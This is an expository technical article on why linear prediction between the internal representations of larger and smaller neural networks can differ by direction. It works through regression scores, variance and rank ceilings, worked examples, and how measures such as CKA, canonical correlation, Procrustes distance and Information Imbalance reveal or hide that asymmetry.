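# Asymmetric linear predictability between the representations of larger and smaller neural networks

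## What does it mean for one network to linearly predict another?

Linear predictivity measures how well weighted sums of one neural network's internal values reproduce the internal values of another. To measure it, researchers run both networks on the same inputs, record the values from one layer of each, fit a linear map from the first set of values to the second, and test the map on new inputs. The score depends on which network is used to predict the other. For a large and a small network, the two scores can differ, and the large network is commonly expected to predict the small one better than the reverse. One possible interpretation of this asymmetry is that the larger network represents everything the smaller one does, and more.

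### Layers, activations and matrices

A neural network is a chain of functions called layers. Each layer turns a list of numbers into another list, which becomes the input of the next layer. The numbers a layer produces for a given input are its activations. Each position in the list is a unit, or neuron, and the length of the list is the layer's width. In their survey *Similarity of Neural Network Models*, Klabunde, Schumacher and colleagues (2023) stack the activations for many inputs into a matrix with one row per input and one column per unit. This matrix is the layer's representation of those inputs.

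Running a second network on the same inputs produces a second matrix. Row 17 belongs to the same sentence or picture in both matrices, and likewise for every other row, but there is no such correspondence between their columns.

Many of the networks compared are transformers, the architecture behind current language models. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps one vector for each, called the residual stream. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes how each layer takes a linear projection of this vector as input and adds its output back to the vector. The vector at any depth is therefore the sum of the token's initial embedding and the outputs of all earlier layers. Comparisons between language models typically use this vector, which has hundreds of dimensions in small models and can have tens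 of thousands in large ones.

### Why units do not pair up

Most pairs of networks differ in width, so they can't be compared simply by matching unit 1 of one with unit 1 of the other, unit 2 with unit 2, and so on. In Pythia, a family of open language models trained on identical data, the residual stream has 1,024 dimensions in the 410-million-parameter model and 2,048 in the 1.4-billion-parameter model.

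Comparing two networks unit by unit would not work well even if their layers had equal widths, because the order of units is arbitrary. If you swap two units in a layer, along with the matching weights in the next layer, the network computes exactly what it did before.

The residual stream of a transformer can be rotated or reflected, not just reordered, without changing what the network computes, provided the weights are changed to match. Suppose one block of the network computes F(x) = W_out σ(W_in x), where x is the residual vector, W_in and W_out are weight matrices and σ is a nonlinear step. Let Q be an orthogonal matrix (a rotation or reflection), so that QᵀQ is the identity. If we replace x by Qx, W_in by W_in Qᵀ, and W_out by Q W_out, the nonlinear step receives W_in QᵀQx, which equals W_in x, and the block outputs QF(x), the old output in the new coordinates. *Output-aware Residual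 Stream Pruning for Large Language Models* (2026) describes this cancellation and notes that LayerNorm, a normalisation step in many transformers, is an exception because it subtracts the mean across units and so treats one direction differently from the rest.

Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023), in *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, tried the rotation on a trained model whose normalisation step lacked that exception. They multiplied a random rotation into every matrix that touches the residual stream. This changed the test loss, originally about 3.02 nats, by far less than it varies between training runs with different random seeds. However, in large transformers a few coordinates carry values up to 20 times larger than any other, which would be very unlikely if training chose its coordinates at random. Elhage and colleagues provisionally attribute this to Adam, the algorithm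 that adjusts the weights during training. Individual units can therefore stand out even when the network's function does not depend on their coordinates.

*Polymorphism Is Rotation* (2026) proposes the bolder hypothesis that separately trained transformers of the same architecture compute the same function up to a rotation of the residual stream. Its evidence ranges from a two-layer transformer to the 70-million-parameter Pythia, so it does not yet support conclusions about models of different sizes.

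The usual remedy for all of this is to fit a linear map, which expresses each unit of the target network as a weighted sum of all the units of the source network. Reordering, rotation and rescaling are special cases of such a map, and the two networks can have different widths. But a linear map can also stretch some directions and shrink others, which is more freedom than the symmetries require. Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, object to measures that ignore such stretching, because networks trained from different starting points tend to share their high-variance directions and because training is sensitive to scale. A good linear fit is therefore weaker evidence of similarity than a match up to rotation.

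### From two networks to two scores

The first step is to choose a layer in each network. If the networks have the same number of layers, the layers can be matched by index. *A quantitative analysis of semantic information in deep representations* (Acevedo, Mascaretti et al., 2025) compares networks of unequal depth at equal relative depth, so a layer halfway up one is paired with a layer halfway up the other. *Transferring Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching* (Chen, Merullo et al., 2025) instead fixes a layer in the smaller model and searches the larger one for the layer with the highest average correlation under SVCCA, a method that discards the low-variance directions of each matrix and then finds the weighted sums that correlate best. The paper pairs layer 6 of the 12-layer GPT-2 small with layer 10 of the 24-layer GPT-2 medium, whereas equal relative depth would give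 layer 12. Comparing how well each network predicts the other requires the same pair of layers both ways, because otherwise the scores may differ only because the layers do.

For text, the researcher must also choose how to represent each input, because a network produces one vector per token and the regression needs one row per input. The last token's vector is a natural candidate in models that process text from left to right, because by then the network has had access to the whole sentence. The alternatives are to average the token vectors or concatenate them. Acevedo and colleagues tested all three on DeepSeek-V3, a language model with 671 billion parameters, using English sentences and their Italian translations. They used Information Imbalance, which measures whether the nearest neighbours of an input in one representation are also near it in the other; lower values mean better prediction.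 Averages over several tokens gave the lowest values in the English-to-Italian direction, and the last token alone did clearly worse. Researchers can also treat each token as its own row, but then the two networks must split text in the same way, or the researcher has to map the pieces back to whole words.

The researcher then centres each column by subtracting its mean, so that the map has to account for variation between inputs and gets no credit for a constant offset. *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* (2026) computes the means from the training inputs alone and subtracts the same means from the test inputs, which keeps information about the test set out of the fit. Some studies instead add a constant term to the map, which makes it affine and has the same effect as centring.

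Let L be the centred matrix of the larger network and S that of the smaller one, with the same inputs in their rows. The large-to-small fit looks for a matrix of coefficients B such that LB comes close to S. The standard tool is ridge regression, whose solution is

B = (LᵀL + λI)⁻¹ LᵀS.

Ridge regression minimises the squared prediction error plus a penalty, λ times the sum of the squared coefficients. The penalty shrinks coefficients that the data determine poorly, which happens when source units are numerous, noisy or strongly correlated. This makes predictions slightly less accurate on the inputs used for fitting but more accurate on new ones.

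The score comes from inputs that played no part in the fit. With L and S now standing for those inputs,

R²(L→S) = 1 − ‖S − LB‖² / ‖S‖²,

where ‖·‖² is the sum of the squares of all entries. A value of 1 means perfect prediction and 0 means no better than predicting the mean; a bad map can score below 0. The part that the map misses, S − LB, is the residual. Because the sums run over all target units together, units with large variance dominate the score, and the outlying coordinates of transformers can weigh heavily in it. Averaging a separate R² for each unit would weight them equally and could give a different number.

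Kornblith and colleagues give the same formula for the inputs used in the fit, and their analysis shows why held-out data matter. Once the source has as many independent units as there are inputs, an unpenalised regression fits any target perfectly, even random noise. A wider source network allows a perfect fit on more inputs, so a score computed on the fitted inputs would favour large-to-small prediction even if the two networks' representations were unrelated.

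In *Wiring Beats Blending*, Yenugula (2026) fitted ridge regression maps from Pythia 1.4B to Pythia 410M on 8,000 inputs and obtained a mean R² of 0.844 on 2,000 held-out inputs. This result covers only the large-to-small direction.

The last step is to swap source and target and fit again, on the same layers, inputs and split. This second map, C, makes SC approximate L. It is a new regression, not the inverse of the first map, which goes from 2,048 dimensions to 1,024 and so has no inverse. The asymmetry is the difference between R²(L→S) and R²(S→L). Instead of running two separate regressions, Chen and colleagues train an "up" and a "down" map together, with an extra penalty when applying both fails to return the original activations, so each map depends partly on the other.

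### Why the map is linear

A more flexible map, such as a small neural network, would usually predict better given enough data, but it could hide the differences between representations that a comparison is meant to find. *Beyond linear regression* (Ivanova, Schrimpf and colleagues, 2022) discusses this problem in neuroscience, where researchers fit maps from artificial networks to recordings of brain activity. Its example is a test of whether an early or a late layer of a vision network better matches a brain area. A powerful nonlinear map could turn the early layer's features into the late layer's, and the test would no longer distinguish the two layers. The same problem arises between two artificial networks. Each layer of a network is a nonlinear function of the input, so a sufficiently powerful map could recompute the smaller network's activations from any representation that still identifies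 the input.

Another reason to use a linear map is that each transformer layer takes in the residual stream through a linear projection. Normalisation aside, anything a linear map can extract is therefore available to the next layer without further computation.

A low linear score does not prove that the source lacks the information, because the source may hold it in a form that weighted sums cannot extract. Ivanova and colleagues accept flexible maps when the question is only whether the information is present, and they would prefer that researchers estimate a map's complexity rather than classify it as linear or nonlinear.

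### Three meanings of "larger"

A "larger" network may have more parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), have wider layers, or be more capable at its task. These usually increase together, as they do from Pythia 410M to Pythia 1.4B, but not always. According to the model table in *Measuring Structured Predictability in Neural Training Dynamics* (2026), Pythia 1B and Pythia 1.4B both have a width of 2,048, but the first has 16 layers and the second has 24. Models of the same nominal size can also differ in width. Qwen2.5-7B has 3,584 dimensions and Mistral-7B has 4,096.

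More parameters also don't guarantee a better representation. Acevedo and colleagues compared two vision networks on pairs of different pictures from the same category. DinoV2-large, with about 300 million parameters, reached an Information Imbalance of about 0.35 between the two pictures of a pair, averaged over both directions. Image-gpt-large, with 1.4 billion parameters, got no lower than about 0.65. The smaller network was better at placing pictures from the same category close together, which Acevedo and colleagues connect to differences in how the two networks were trained.

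Width affects linear regression between networks regardless of what they have learned, because a linear map from the smaller network to the larger one cannot produce more independent directions than the smaller network has units. An asymmetry between a wide, capable network and a narrow, weaker one is therefore not necessarily caused by the difference in capability.

### The claim, and two pictures of the larger network

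Acevedo and colleagues found that, on identical English text, the activations of DeepSeek-V3 predicted those of the 8-billion-parameter Llama3-8b far better than the reverse in the second half of the two networks. At intermediate depths, up to roughly the halfway point, neither direction had the advantage. They measured this with Information Imbalance and left it to future work to test whether linear maps behave in the same way. The linear version of the claim is that R²(L→S) is higher than R²(S→L) for the same layers and inputs.

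The claim matters to anyone who hopes to inspect a strong system with the help of a weaker, better understood one, because it bears on which of two pictures is closer to the truth. In the first, the smaller representation is nested in the larger: S equals LB plus noise for some matrix B, and L also varies in ways that no linear function of S captures. A weighted sum of the larger network's units then reproduces, up to noise, any distinction that the smaller network represents along some direction of its activations, such as that between questions and statements. In the second, the larger representation is alien. The larger network may handle questions and statements perfectly well, but no simple map from its activations recovers the distinction as the smaller network represents it.

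Intermediate cases are possible, in which the larger network linearly represents only some of the smaller one's distinctions. Both definitions depend on what a map can recover from the larger network. A larger network that contains the smaller one and much else would also produce a low small-to-large score, so a low score does not by itself make a representation alien.

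## Why can prediction be easier in one direction than in the other?

Linear regression treats the source and the target differently. It can combine and rescale the source's units freely, but it has to reproduce the target's units at their original scale. The scores can therefore differ between the two directions of prediction. The size of the difference depends on factors such as how many independent dimensions each representation has and how much it varies along them, which have little to do with whether one network's representation contains the other's.

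### Regression as projection

Each unit's values over n inputs form a column of n numbers, or a vector in n-dimensional space. All weighted sums of the source's columns form a subspace. For each target column, least-squares regression finds the nearest point in this subspace, which is the column's perpendicular projection onto it.

Let A be the centred source matrix and Y the centred target matrix. Let Q be an orthonormal basis of A's columns: its own columns have unit length, are perpendicular to one another and span the same subspace. Kornblith and colleagues write A as QR, with R invertible. In the regression solution R cancels, and the fitted values A(AᵀA)⁻¹AᵀY become QQᵀY. The residual is perpendicular to the fitted values, so their squared sizes add up to that of Y, and the score is

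R²(A→Y) = ‖QᵀY‖² / ‖Y‖².

If both networks have a single unit, the fraction of variance that one linearly predicts in the other is the squared correlation between the two units, which is the same in both directions. The two directions can differ only if at least one network has several units. For example, two units that aren't perfectly correlated can perfectly predict a third that is a weighted sum of them, but the third can't perfectly predict both.

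The formula gives an unpenalised map's score on the inputs used to fit it. As the number of inputs grows, the map's held-out score approaches the same value. With limited data, a source with k independent directions explains about k/n of the variance of even an unrelated target on the n fitted inputs. With 8,000 inputs, that is 0.26 for 2,048 directions and 0.13 for 1,024. On held-out inputs, the wider source predicts such a target worse because it has fitted more noise.

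The source enters the formula only through Q, so stretching or shrinking its directions changes nothing. The target, by contrast, enters with its variances. To see their effect, split the target into its principal components, which are perpendicular directions ordered by how much the activations vary along them. Let vᵢ be the variance along the i-th component, and cᵢ the share of that component's variation that a weighted sum of source units reproduces. Kornblith and colleagues show that the score is then a weighted average of these shares:

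R²(A→Y) = (v₁c₁ + v₂c₂ + …) / (v₁ + v₂ + …).

Unequal variances can produce an asymmetry even between networks of the same width. Suppose one network has two independent units, a and b, with variances 9 and 1. Another has a rescaled copy of a and an unrelated unit e, each with variance 1. Linear regression from the second network to the first explains 0.9 of the variance, while regression from the first to the second explains only 0.5. Neither network contains all of the other's features, but the first is easier to predict because a larger share of its variance lies in the feature they have in common.

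With a ridge penalty, the source's scale matters too. The penalty multiplies the part of the prediction along each source direction by s²/(s² + λ), where s² is the sum of squares along that direction and λ is the penalty strength, so a feature with low variance in the source contributes less. Kutluozen, Internò and Klindt (2026), in *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?*, saw this effect when they predicted object positions in simple drawn scenes from an untrained copy of DINOv3-B/16, a vision transformer with 768 dimensions. The average R² was 0.33 with a fixed penalty and 0.66 when they chose the penalty by cross-validation, which tries several values on data left out of the fit.

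### The principal-component ceiling

The number of independent directions in the source limits how well it can predict. Each share cᵢ lies between 0 and 1, and all the shares together add up to at most k, the number of independent directions in the source. The best possible source with k directions therefore reproduces the k target components with the largest variance and nothing else, which gives

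R²(A→Y) ≤ (v₁ + … + vₖ) / (v₁ + v₂ + …).

Kutluozen and colleagues prove this ceiling for predicting a network's activations from a list of known factors, such as object positions. The proof uses only the number of independent directions in the source, so it also applies when the source is another network. The source reaches the ceiling only if it captures the k leading components completely.

Here k is the rank of the source, which can be lower than its width because a unit that is constant or a weighted sum of other units doesn't increase the rank. If the smaller network has 1,024 independent directions and the larger one has 2,048, the ceiling is below 1 for predicting the larger network from the smaller one and exactly 1 for predicting the smaller from the larger.

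How well a source with few directions can linearly predict a wide target depends on how the target's variance is spread across its own directions. Kutluozen and colleagues illustrate this with a simulation in which they generate each input by passing two hidden numbers through fixed random cosine functions. They trained a small network with a 1,024-unit layer to report the two numbers, using weight decay, which discourages large weights. Two principal components then carried 99.6% of the layer's variance, and the two numbers predicted the whole layer with an R² of 0.99. In a network of the same width with random weights, the top two components carried about 25% of the variance, and the two numbers predicted the layer with an R² of about 0.2.

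Large pretrained networks can also concentrate their variance in a few components. On one set of drawn scenes, the 12 leading components of DINOv3-B/16, which has 768 dimensions, carried 60.9% of the variance. Any 12 factors could therefore linearly predict at most 60.9% of the variance in that representation, but this limit is far higher than the ratio of dimensions, less than 2%, would suggest.

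Two networks that compute the same function can still have hidden layers of different rank. In *Not all solutions are created equal*, Braun, Grant and Saxe (2025) compared the hidden layers of such networks in a simple linear setting. Their scores were lowest when they predicted a higher-rank layer from a lower-rank one.

### When only the number of directions is left

Whitening rotates a representation onto its principal components and rescales each of them to the same variance. If a researcher whitens both networks, unequal variances can no longer cause an asymmetry. Let Q_L and Q_S be the whitened matrices of the larger and smaller network, scaled so that every column has unit length, and let k_L and k_S be their numbers of independent directions. Then ‖Q_L‖² = k_L and ‖Q_S‖² = k_S, and the projection formula gives

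R²(L→S) = ‖Q_LᵀQ_S‖² / k_S

R²(S→L) = ‖Q_SᵀQ_L‖² / k_L.

The two numerators are equal, because transposing a matrix does not change the sum of its squared entries. Kornblith and colleagues identify this quantity as the sum of the squared canonical correlations, which are the correlations between the best-matching weighted sums of the two networks. Unless both scores are zero, their ratio is therefore

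R²(L→S) / R²(S→L) = k_L / k_S.

This ratio does not depend on what the networks have learned, which affects only the numerator that the two scores share. If the larger network has 2,048 independent directions and the smaller has 1,024, the large-to-small score is always twice the small-to-large score. The scores would be 1 and 0.5 for a perfectly nested pair, and 0.02 and 0.01 for two networks with almost nothing in common.

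A score can also fall steeply mostly because there are more directions to predict. Kutluozen and colleagues whitened the leading components of DINOv3-B/16 and predicted them from 12 object positions. R² was 0.17 for the leading 32 components and 0.01 for all 768. Over the same range, the highest score that any 12 factors could achieve falls from 12/32, or 0.375, to 12/768, or about 0.016. Even the score of 0.01 is therefore more than half of the maximum.

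Without whitening, the exact ratio no longer holds, because each score weights the target's components by their variances. It might seem that effective dimension could take the place of k. A common estimate of it is the participation ratio,

(v₁ + v₂ + …)² / (v₁² + v₂² + …),

which equals k when the variance is spread evenly over k directions and approaches 1 when a single direction dominates. But the score also depends on whether the source and target directions line up. *A Spectral Theory of Neural Prediction and Alignment* (2023) examined how well the activations of artificial networks predict recordings of brain activity, a comparison in one direction only. The participation ratio of the source network correlated poorly with prediction error. In many cases, lower error came mainly from better alignment between the source's directions and the target.

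### Four worked examples

In the table, the letters a to e stand for independent features with mean zero, and each unit carries one feature. A linear map then reproduces a feature either completely or not at all, so each score in the first three rows is the variance of the shared features divided by the total variance of the target. In the last row, X is a standard normal variable and M is a constant. (Features in real networks are correlated, which produces intermediate values. If the closest match to a feature has a correlation of 0.8 with it, the map recovers 0.64 of its variance.)

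| Larger network | Smaller network | R²(L→S) | R²(S→L) | Nested? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (a, b, c), equal variances | (a, b) | 1 | 2/3 | Yes |
| (a, b, c, d), equal variances | (a, e), equal variances | 1/2 | 1/4 | No |
| (a, b, c), variances 90, 9 and 1 | (a, b), variances 90 and 9 | 1 | 0.99 | Yes |
| (X, M(X² − 1)) | (X, 0) | 1 | 1/(1 + 2M²) | Yes, though both hold the same information |

The first row shows the standard case of nesting. The small-to-large score is 2/3, the highest any linear map can reach, because c is independent of a and b. More generally, if the networks share k features of variance 1 and the larger one has m more of variance w, the large-to-small score is 1 and the small-to-large score is k/(k + wm). Kutluozen and colleagues use a case of this form to show that the small-to-large score can fall towards zero while the large-to-small score stays at 1. A network with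 ten features, nested in one with a thousand of equal variance, would have a small-to-large score of 0.01.

In the second row the larger network again predicts the smaller one better, and the ratio of the scores equals the ratio of the dimensions, 4 to 2. Yet the larger network lacks e, which accounts for half of the smaller network's variance. So a higher score in that direction doesn't show that the larger network contains all of the smaller one's features, and neither does a large gap between the scores. If the larger network had ten features of equal variance and shared only a with the smaller one, the scores would be 1/2 and 1/10, and the gap of 0.4 would be wider than the gap of 1/3 in the nested pair.

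With variances of 90, 9 and 1, the two scores are almost equal, although the smaller network still lacks c, as in the first row. Rescaling the three units to equal variance would lower the small-to-large score from 0.99 to 2/3 without changing what the smaller network represents. Despite its low variance, c can still be important, because the next layer can amplify it with large weights.

The large-to-small score can also be high when the larger network lacks a feature that the smaller one represents, if that feature has low variance. Suppose the smaller network represents feature a with variance 99 and feature e with variance 1, and the larger network represents a but not e. The large-to-small score is then 0.99.

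Neuroscientists face the same problem when they compare vision models with human brains. *Beyond Prediction Accuracy* (2026) uses repeated brain scans of people looking at images to find which dimensions of a brain's response are reproducible. It then checks which of these dimensions a vision model, or another person's brain, can predict. It concludes that overall accuracy can hide mismatches that this breakdown reveals.

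### Information and linear access

In the first three rows of the table, the smaller network lacks a feature. In the last row, the two representations hold the same information, since anyone who knows X can compute M(X² − 1), but they differ in what a weighted sum can extract.

For a standard normal X, the variable X² − 1 has mean 0 and variance 2. Its covariance with X is E[X³] − E[X] = 0, so the best linear prediction of the larger network's second unit is the constant 0. The larger network's total variance is 1 + 2M², and a linear map from the smaller network explains only the 1 that comes from X. The small-to-large score is therefore 1/(1 + 2M²), which is 1/3 for M = 1 and about 0.05 for M = 3. In the other direction, the score is 1 because the larger network's first unit is X.

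The example comes from *Representation Trajectories Matters* (De la Jara, Rodriguez-Opazo and colleagues, 2026), which uses it for two successive layers of one network. The earlier layer is (X, 0) and the later one is (X, M(X² − 1)). The network computes the later layer from the earlier one, so the later layer cannot contain information that the earlier one lacked. The later layer still predicts the earlier one perfectly, while the earlier layer predicts the later one badly. De la Jara and colleagues conclude that easier prediction in one direction is not evidence of causal or temporal order, since it can result from restricting the map.

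They also found a similar pattern in trained vision models. They used several kinds of small neural network to predict layers from one another in both directions, and predicting earlier layers from later ones was easier in every case. These networks were not linear. The experiments also kept only one vector per image at each layer, so part of the difference could come from image regions that this vector leaves out.

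Mutual information, the usual measure of how much knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about another, is symmetric, so it cannot show which direction of prediction is easier. Kornblith and colleagues reject it for comparing representations because invertible transformations, however complicated, leave it unchanged. In a network whose layers are all invertible, the mutual information between any two layers equals the entropy of the input, so every layer would look equivalent to every other.

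Two networks can even carry the same information when neither linearly predicts the other. Suppose one network's only unit is X, a standard normal variable. The other network's only unit equals X when X lies between −1.54 and 1.54, and −X otherwise. Each unit determines the other exactly, because applying the same rule to the second unit recovers X. However, the positive relationship in the middle of the range cancels the negative relationship in the tails, so R² is approximately 0 in both directions.

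A wider layer can make more information linearly recoverable because it computes more nonlinear functions of the input, each of which the linear map can use. Kutluozen and colleagues prove a version of the classical result that a linear map can approximate any target from a broad class of smooth functions if it has enough random features, which are nonlinear functions with randomly chosen parameters. The number of features that suffices is proportional to the number of targets and to a measure of their complexity, and inversely proportional to the permitted squared error. In the paper's simulation, even a network with random weights allowed almost perfect linear recovery of the two hidden numbers once its layer had about 100 units.

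This gives a large network another advantage as a source. It may predict a smaller network well because it computes many functions of the input, rather than because training led both networks to the same features. Comparing the large network with an untrained one of the same width helps separate these two explanations.

### Reading the scores

R²(L→S) is 1 if and only if every unit of the smaller network is a weighted sum of the larger network's units, whatever the widths and variances of the two representations. The value of this score is therefore direct evidence of whether the smaller representation is nested in the larger one. If the smaller network's activations contain noise of their own, the score cannot exceed the share of their variance that is not noise.

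A score below 1 is harder to interpret. Yenugula's held-out mean score of 0.844 for predicting Pythia 410M from Pythia 1.4B leaves 0.156 unexplained, which could be noise, features that the larger model lacks, features that it holds only in nonlinear form, or error from a limited fit. Low-variance features barely affect the total, so even a score close to 1 can't show that nothing is missing without a breakdown by component.

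Finding that large-to-small prediction is easier, or by how much, does not by itself show that the smaller representation is contained in the larger. In the examples, the gap between the two scores is 0.01 for one nested pair, 1/3 for another, and 0.4 for a pair in which the larger network lacks half of the smaller one's variance.

Dividing the small-to-large score by its ceiling, as Kutluozen and colleagues do in their tests of linear probes, makes it somewhat more useful. The nested pair with equal variances scores 2/3 out of a possible 2/3, while (a, e) scores 1/4 out of a possible 1/2. A smaller network that reaches the ceiling must be nested, because all its directions then lie within the larger network's leading components. But a nested network can fall short of the ceiling. For M = 1, the leading component of (X, M(X² − 1)) is the quadratic unit, with variance 2, so a source with one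 direction could score up to 2/3. The smaller network scores only 1/3 because it shares the lower-variance direction with the larger one.

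## Which similarity measures show a direction, and which hide it?

Researchers often compare networks with symmetric measures, which give one score per pair. That score can show that two representations differ, but not which contains more information. Directional measures give two scores, one in each direction, but the meaning of the difference between them depends on the measure.

We can test the measures on two of the earlier worked examples, in which all units have equal variance. In the nested pair, (a, b, c) and (a, b), regression R² is 1 from large to small and 2/3 from small to large. In the overlapping pair, (a, b, c, d) and (a, e), R² is 1/2 from large to small and 1/4 from small to large.

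### Linear CKA

Centred kernel alignment (CKA) compares how two networks relate inputs to one another. For each network, take the dot product between the activations of every two inputs. This gives the matrices LLᵀ and SSᵀ, which have the same size whatever the widths of the networks. Linear CKA is the cosine between the two matrices, treated as long vectors, and Kornblith and colleagues show that it equals

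CKA(L, S) = ‖LᵀS‖² / (‖LᵀL‖ ‖SᵀS‖).

Exchanging L and S doesn't change the score. Rotating either network's activations or multiplying them all by one constant doesn't change it either, but stretching them along a single direction does.

The nested pair has a CKA score of 2/√(3 × 2), or 0.82, and the overlapping pair has a score of 1/√(4 × 2), or 0.35. An identical pair would score 1, so CKA does show that the nested networks differ, but the score is 0.82 whichever network comes first.

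When all variances are equal, linear CKA is the geometric mean of the two regression scores. For the nested pair, it is √(1 × 2/3) ≈ 0.82. Very different pairs of networks can therefore have the same CKA. If a one-feature network is nested in a four-feature network, the regression scores are 1 and 1/4, so the CKA is 0.5. Two four-feature networks that share two features also have a CKA of 0.5, because both regression scores are 1/2, although neither network contains the other.

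CKA weights each match between two principal components by the product of their variances, so when variances are unequal, low-variance features barely affect the score. For example, if the larger network has features a, b and c with variances 90, 9 and 1, and the smaller one has only a, with variance 90, CKA is 0.995 but small-to-large R² is 0.90.

Cloos, Li and colleagues (2024) demonstrated this in *Differentiable Optimization of Similarity Scores Between Models and Brains* by adjusting random noise to make it more similar to a reference dataset. With a simplified dataset modelled on monkey brain recordings, the noise picked up the second principal component at a much higher score under CKA than under Procrustes distance (described below). With one set of real recordings, CKA came close to 1 while it was still harder to tell from the optimised data than from the recordings which of two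 tasks the monkey was performing.

CKA is nevertheless very good at finding corresponding layers. Kornblith and colleagues trained ten convolutional networks (a common type of vision network) with the same architecture from different random starting points, then looked for each layer's closest match in the other networks. Linear CKA identified the right layer 99.3% of the time, compared with 45.4% for linear regression, with the scores of the two directions added together, and 10.6% for mean squared canonical correlation. The test evaluates how well a measure matches the same stage of processing across networks of equal size, and doesn't check whether it can show which of two representations is richer.

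### Canonical correlation

Canonical correlations come from pairing weighted sums of the two networks: first the best-matching pair, then the best pair uncorrelated with it, and so on until the smaller network has no independent directions left. If ρᵢ is the i-th of these correlations and k_S is the smaller network's number of independent directions, the mean squared canonical correlation is

(ρ₁² + ρ₂² + …) / k_S = ‖Q_LᵀQ_S‖² / k_S,

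where Q_L and Q_S are the whitened matrices from before. Any invertible linear map of either network leaves it unchanged.

The nested pair scores 1, the same as an identical pair, and the overlapping pair scores 1/2. These scores equal the large-to-small regression scores. The formula is symmetric only because it always divides by the smaller dimension, whichever network comes first, so it gives the score for only the easier direction.

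If the larger network has as many independent directions as there are inputs, its score with any other network is 1. Unpenalised regression also fits any target perfectly in that case.

A variant called projection-weighted canonical correlation weights each ρᵢ by how much of one network's activations the corresponding weighted sum accounts for. The result depends on which network is used to compute the weights, so the measure is directional. But it averages only over the matched pairs of weighted sums, and in the nested example every such pair is perfectly correlated, so the measure gives 1 in both directions and does not detect c.

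### Procrustes distance

Procrustes distance allows only rotations and reflections. For networks of equal width it is

d(L, S) = min ‖L − SQ‖,

where the minimum runs over all orthogonal matrices Q. The angular version first scales both matrices to the same overall size and reports the remaining angle between them after the best rotation.

Williams, Kunz and colleagues (2021) explain in *Generalized Shape Metrics on Neural Representations* why Procrustes distance is symmetric. A rotation preserves lengths and can be undone by another rotation, so aligning S with L leaves the same error as aligning L with S. But regression may flatten some directions completely, and no map can undo that. Procrustes distance also satisfies the triangle inequality, so two networks that are both close to a third must be fairly close to each other. This helps researchers sort large collections of networks into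 groups.

To compare networks of different widths, Williams and colleagues suggest first padding the narrower matrix with columns of zeros or using principal component analysis (PCA) to reduce the representations to a common width. The choice can change the result. With padding, the angle is 35° for the nested pair and 69° for the overlapping pair. Suppose instead that the larger network has features a, b and c with variances 90, 9 and 1, and the smaller one has a and b with variances 90 and 9. Using PCA to reduce the larger network to its two leading components removes c, the only feature the smaller network lacks, so the distance falls to zero.

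High-variance directions dominate Procrustes distance less than they dominate CKA. On the dataset where Cloos and colleagues optimised both measures together, a high Procrustes similarity implied a high CKA, but not vice versa.

### Comparing distances and neighbours

Representational similarity analysis (RSA), which comes from neuroscience, builds a table of dissimilarities between all pairs of inputs for each network. Let D_L and D_S be these tables. The score is usually Spearman's rank correlation between their entries:

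RSA(L, S) = ρ_Spearman(D_L, D_S).

If the dissimilarities are Euclidean distances, rotating a network's representation doesn't change the score. Any other transformation that preserves the order of the distances also leaves it unchanged, because the correlation uses only ranks.

Neighbourhood overlap considers only the closest inputs. Let N_L(i) and N_S(i) be the k nearest neighbours of input i in the two networks. The score is the average share of neighbours that they have in common:

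NO(L, S) = average over i of |N_L(i) ∩ N_S(i)| / k.

Both measures give the nested pair a score below 1, because c changes the distances between inputs in the larger network. Neither shows which network has c.

Acevedo and colleagues point out that neighbourhood overlap can also understate similarity. If k is 10 and an input's tenth neighbour in one network is its eleventh in the other, that neighbour counts as a miss, however close the two inputs are. When the researchers compared DeepSeek-V3's representations of English sentences and their Italian translations, the overlap never rose above about 0.4, even at the layers that were most similar by every measure.

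### Information Imbalance, step by step

Kornblith and colleagues show that regression R² equals, up to a scaling factor, linear CKA between the whitened source and the unwhitened target, and this difference in treatment makes it directional. Information Imbalance gets its direction from neighbours instead. *Ranking the information content of distance measures* (2021) introduced it as a way to compare two definitions of distance on the same data. To compute it from network A to network B:

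1. For each input i, find its nearest neighbour j among the other inputs, using distances in A.
2. Rank all the other inputs by their distance from i in B, and note the rank of j.
3. Average this rank over all inputs.
4. Multiply by 2/(N − 1), where N is the number of inputs.

As a formula,

Δ(A→B) = 2/(N − 1) × (average rank in B of the nearest neighbour in A).

If every nearest neighbour in A is also the nearest in B, the average rank is 1 and Δ is almost 0. If the two networks are unrelated, the average rank is about half the number of inputs and Δ is about 1. With 1,001 inputs and an average rank of 40, Δ is 0.08.

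The two directions can differ because two inputs may be close in one network and far apart in the other. In the nested pair, inputs that are close in (a, b, c) must also be close in (a, b), but inputs that are close in (a, b) can still differ greatly in c. If the features are Gaussian, Δ approaches 0 large-to-small and 1/3 small-to-large as the number of inputs grows. For the overlapping pair, the limits are about 0.56 and 0.74. The larger network is the better predictor in both pairs, but its Δ approaches 0 only in the nested pair.

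Equivalence therefore requires both Δ(A→B) and Δ(B→A) to be near 0. *Physically-Relevant Information Learning in High-Dimensional Time-Derivatives Spaces* (2026) treats a Δ(A→B) of 0 as equivalent information, but the nested pair shows that one value of 0 isn't enough. *Compressing local atomic neighbourhood descriptors* (2021), which applies the measure to descriptions of atoms' surroundings, more accurately interprets a value of 0 to mean that A contains the information in B.

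### The synthetic Gaussian tests

Acevedo and colleagues tested Information Imbalance on artificial data in which they knew which variable held more information. In one test, X was a vector of 10 independent Gaussian variables, and Y was a linear transformation of X plus noise. They varied the rank of the transformation from 1 to 10, and at low rank Y retains only a few directions of X. They computed Information Imbalance in both directions, along with CKA, RSA and neighbourhood overlap, from 2,500 samples.

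Information Imbalance correctly identified X as the more informative variable, with Δ(X→Y) clearly lower than Δ(Y→X). The other three measures followed the overall loss of similarity as the rank fell, but they are symmetric, so they cannot show which variable is more informative. The test did not include regression, which would also have revealed the direction at low rank. If Y retains r of the 10 directions, it can linearly explain at most r/10 of the variance of X, while only the noise limits prediction from X to Y.

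In a test closer to the question of nesting, Acevedo and colleagues compared a Gaussian vector with a shorter vector containing only some of its components. Information Imbalance showed the expected asymmetry when the full vector had 100 components, but the gap between the two directions became small when it had 100,000. In so many dimensions, an input's nearest neighbour is hardly closer than any other input, so it carries little information about a small subset of the components.

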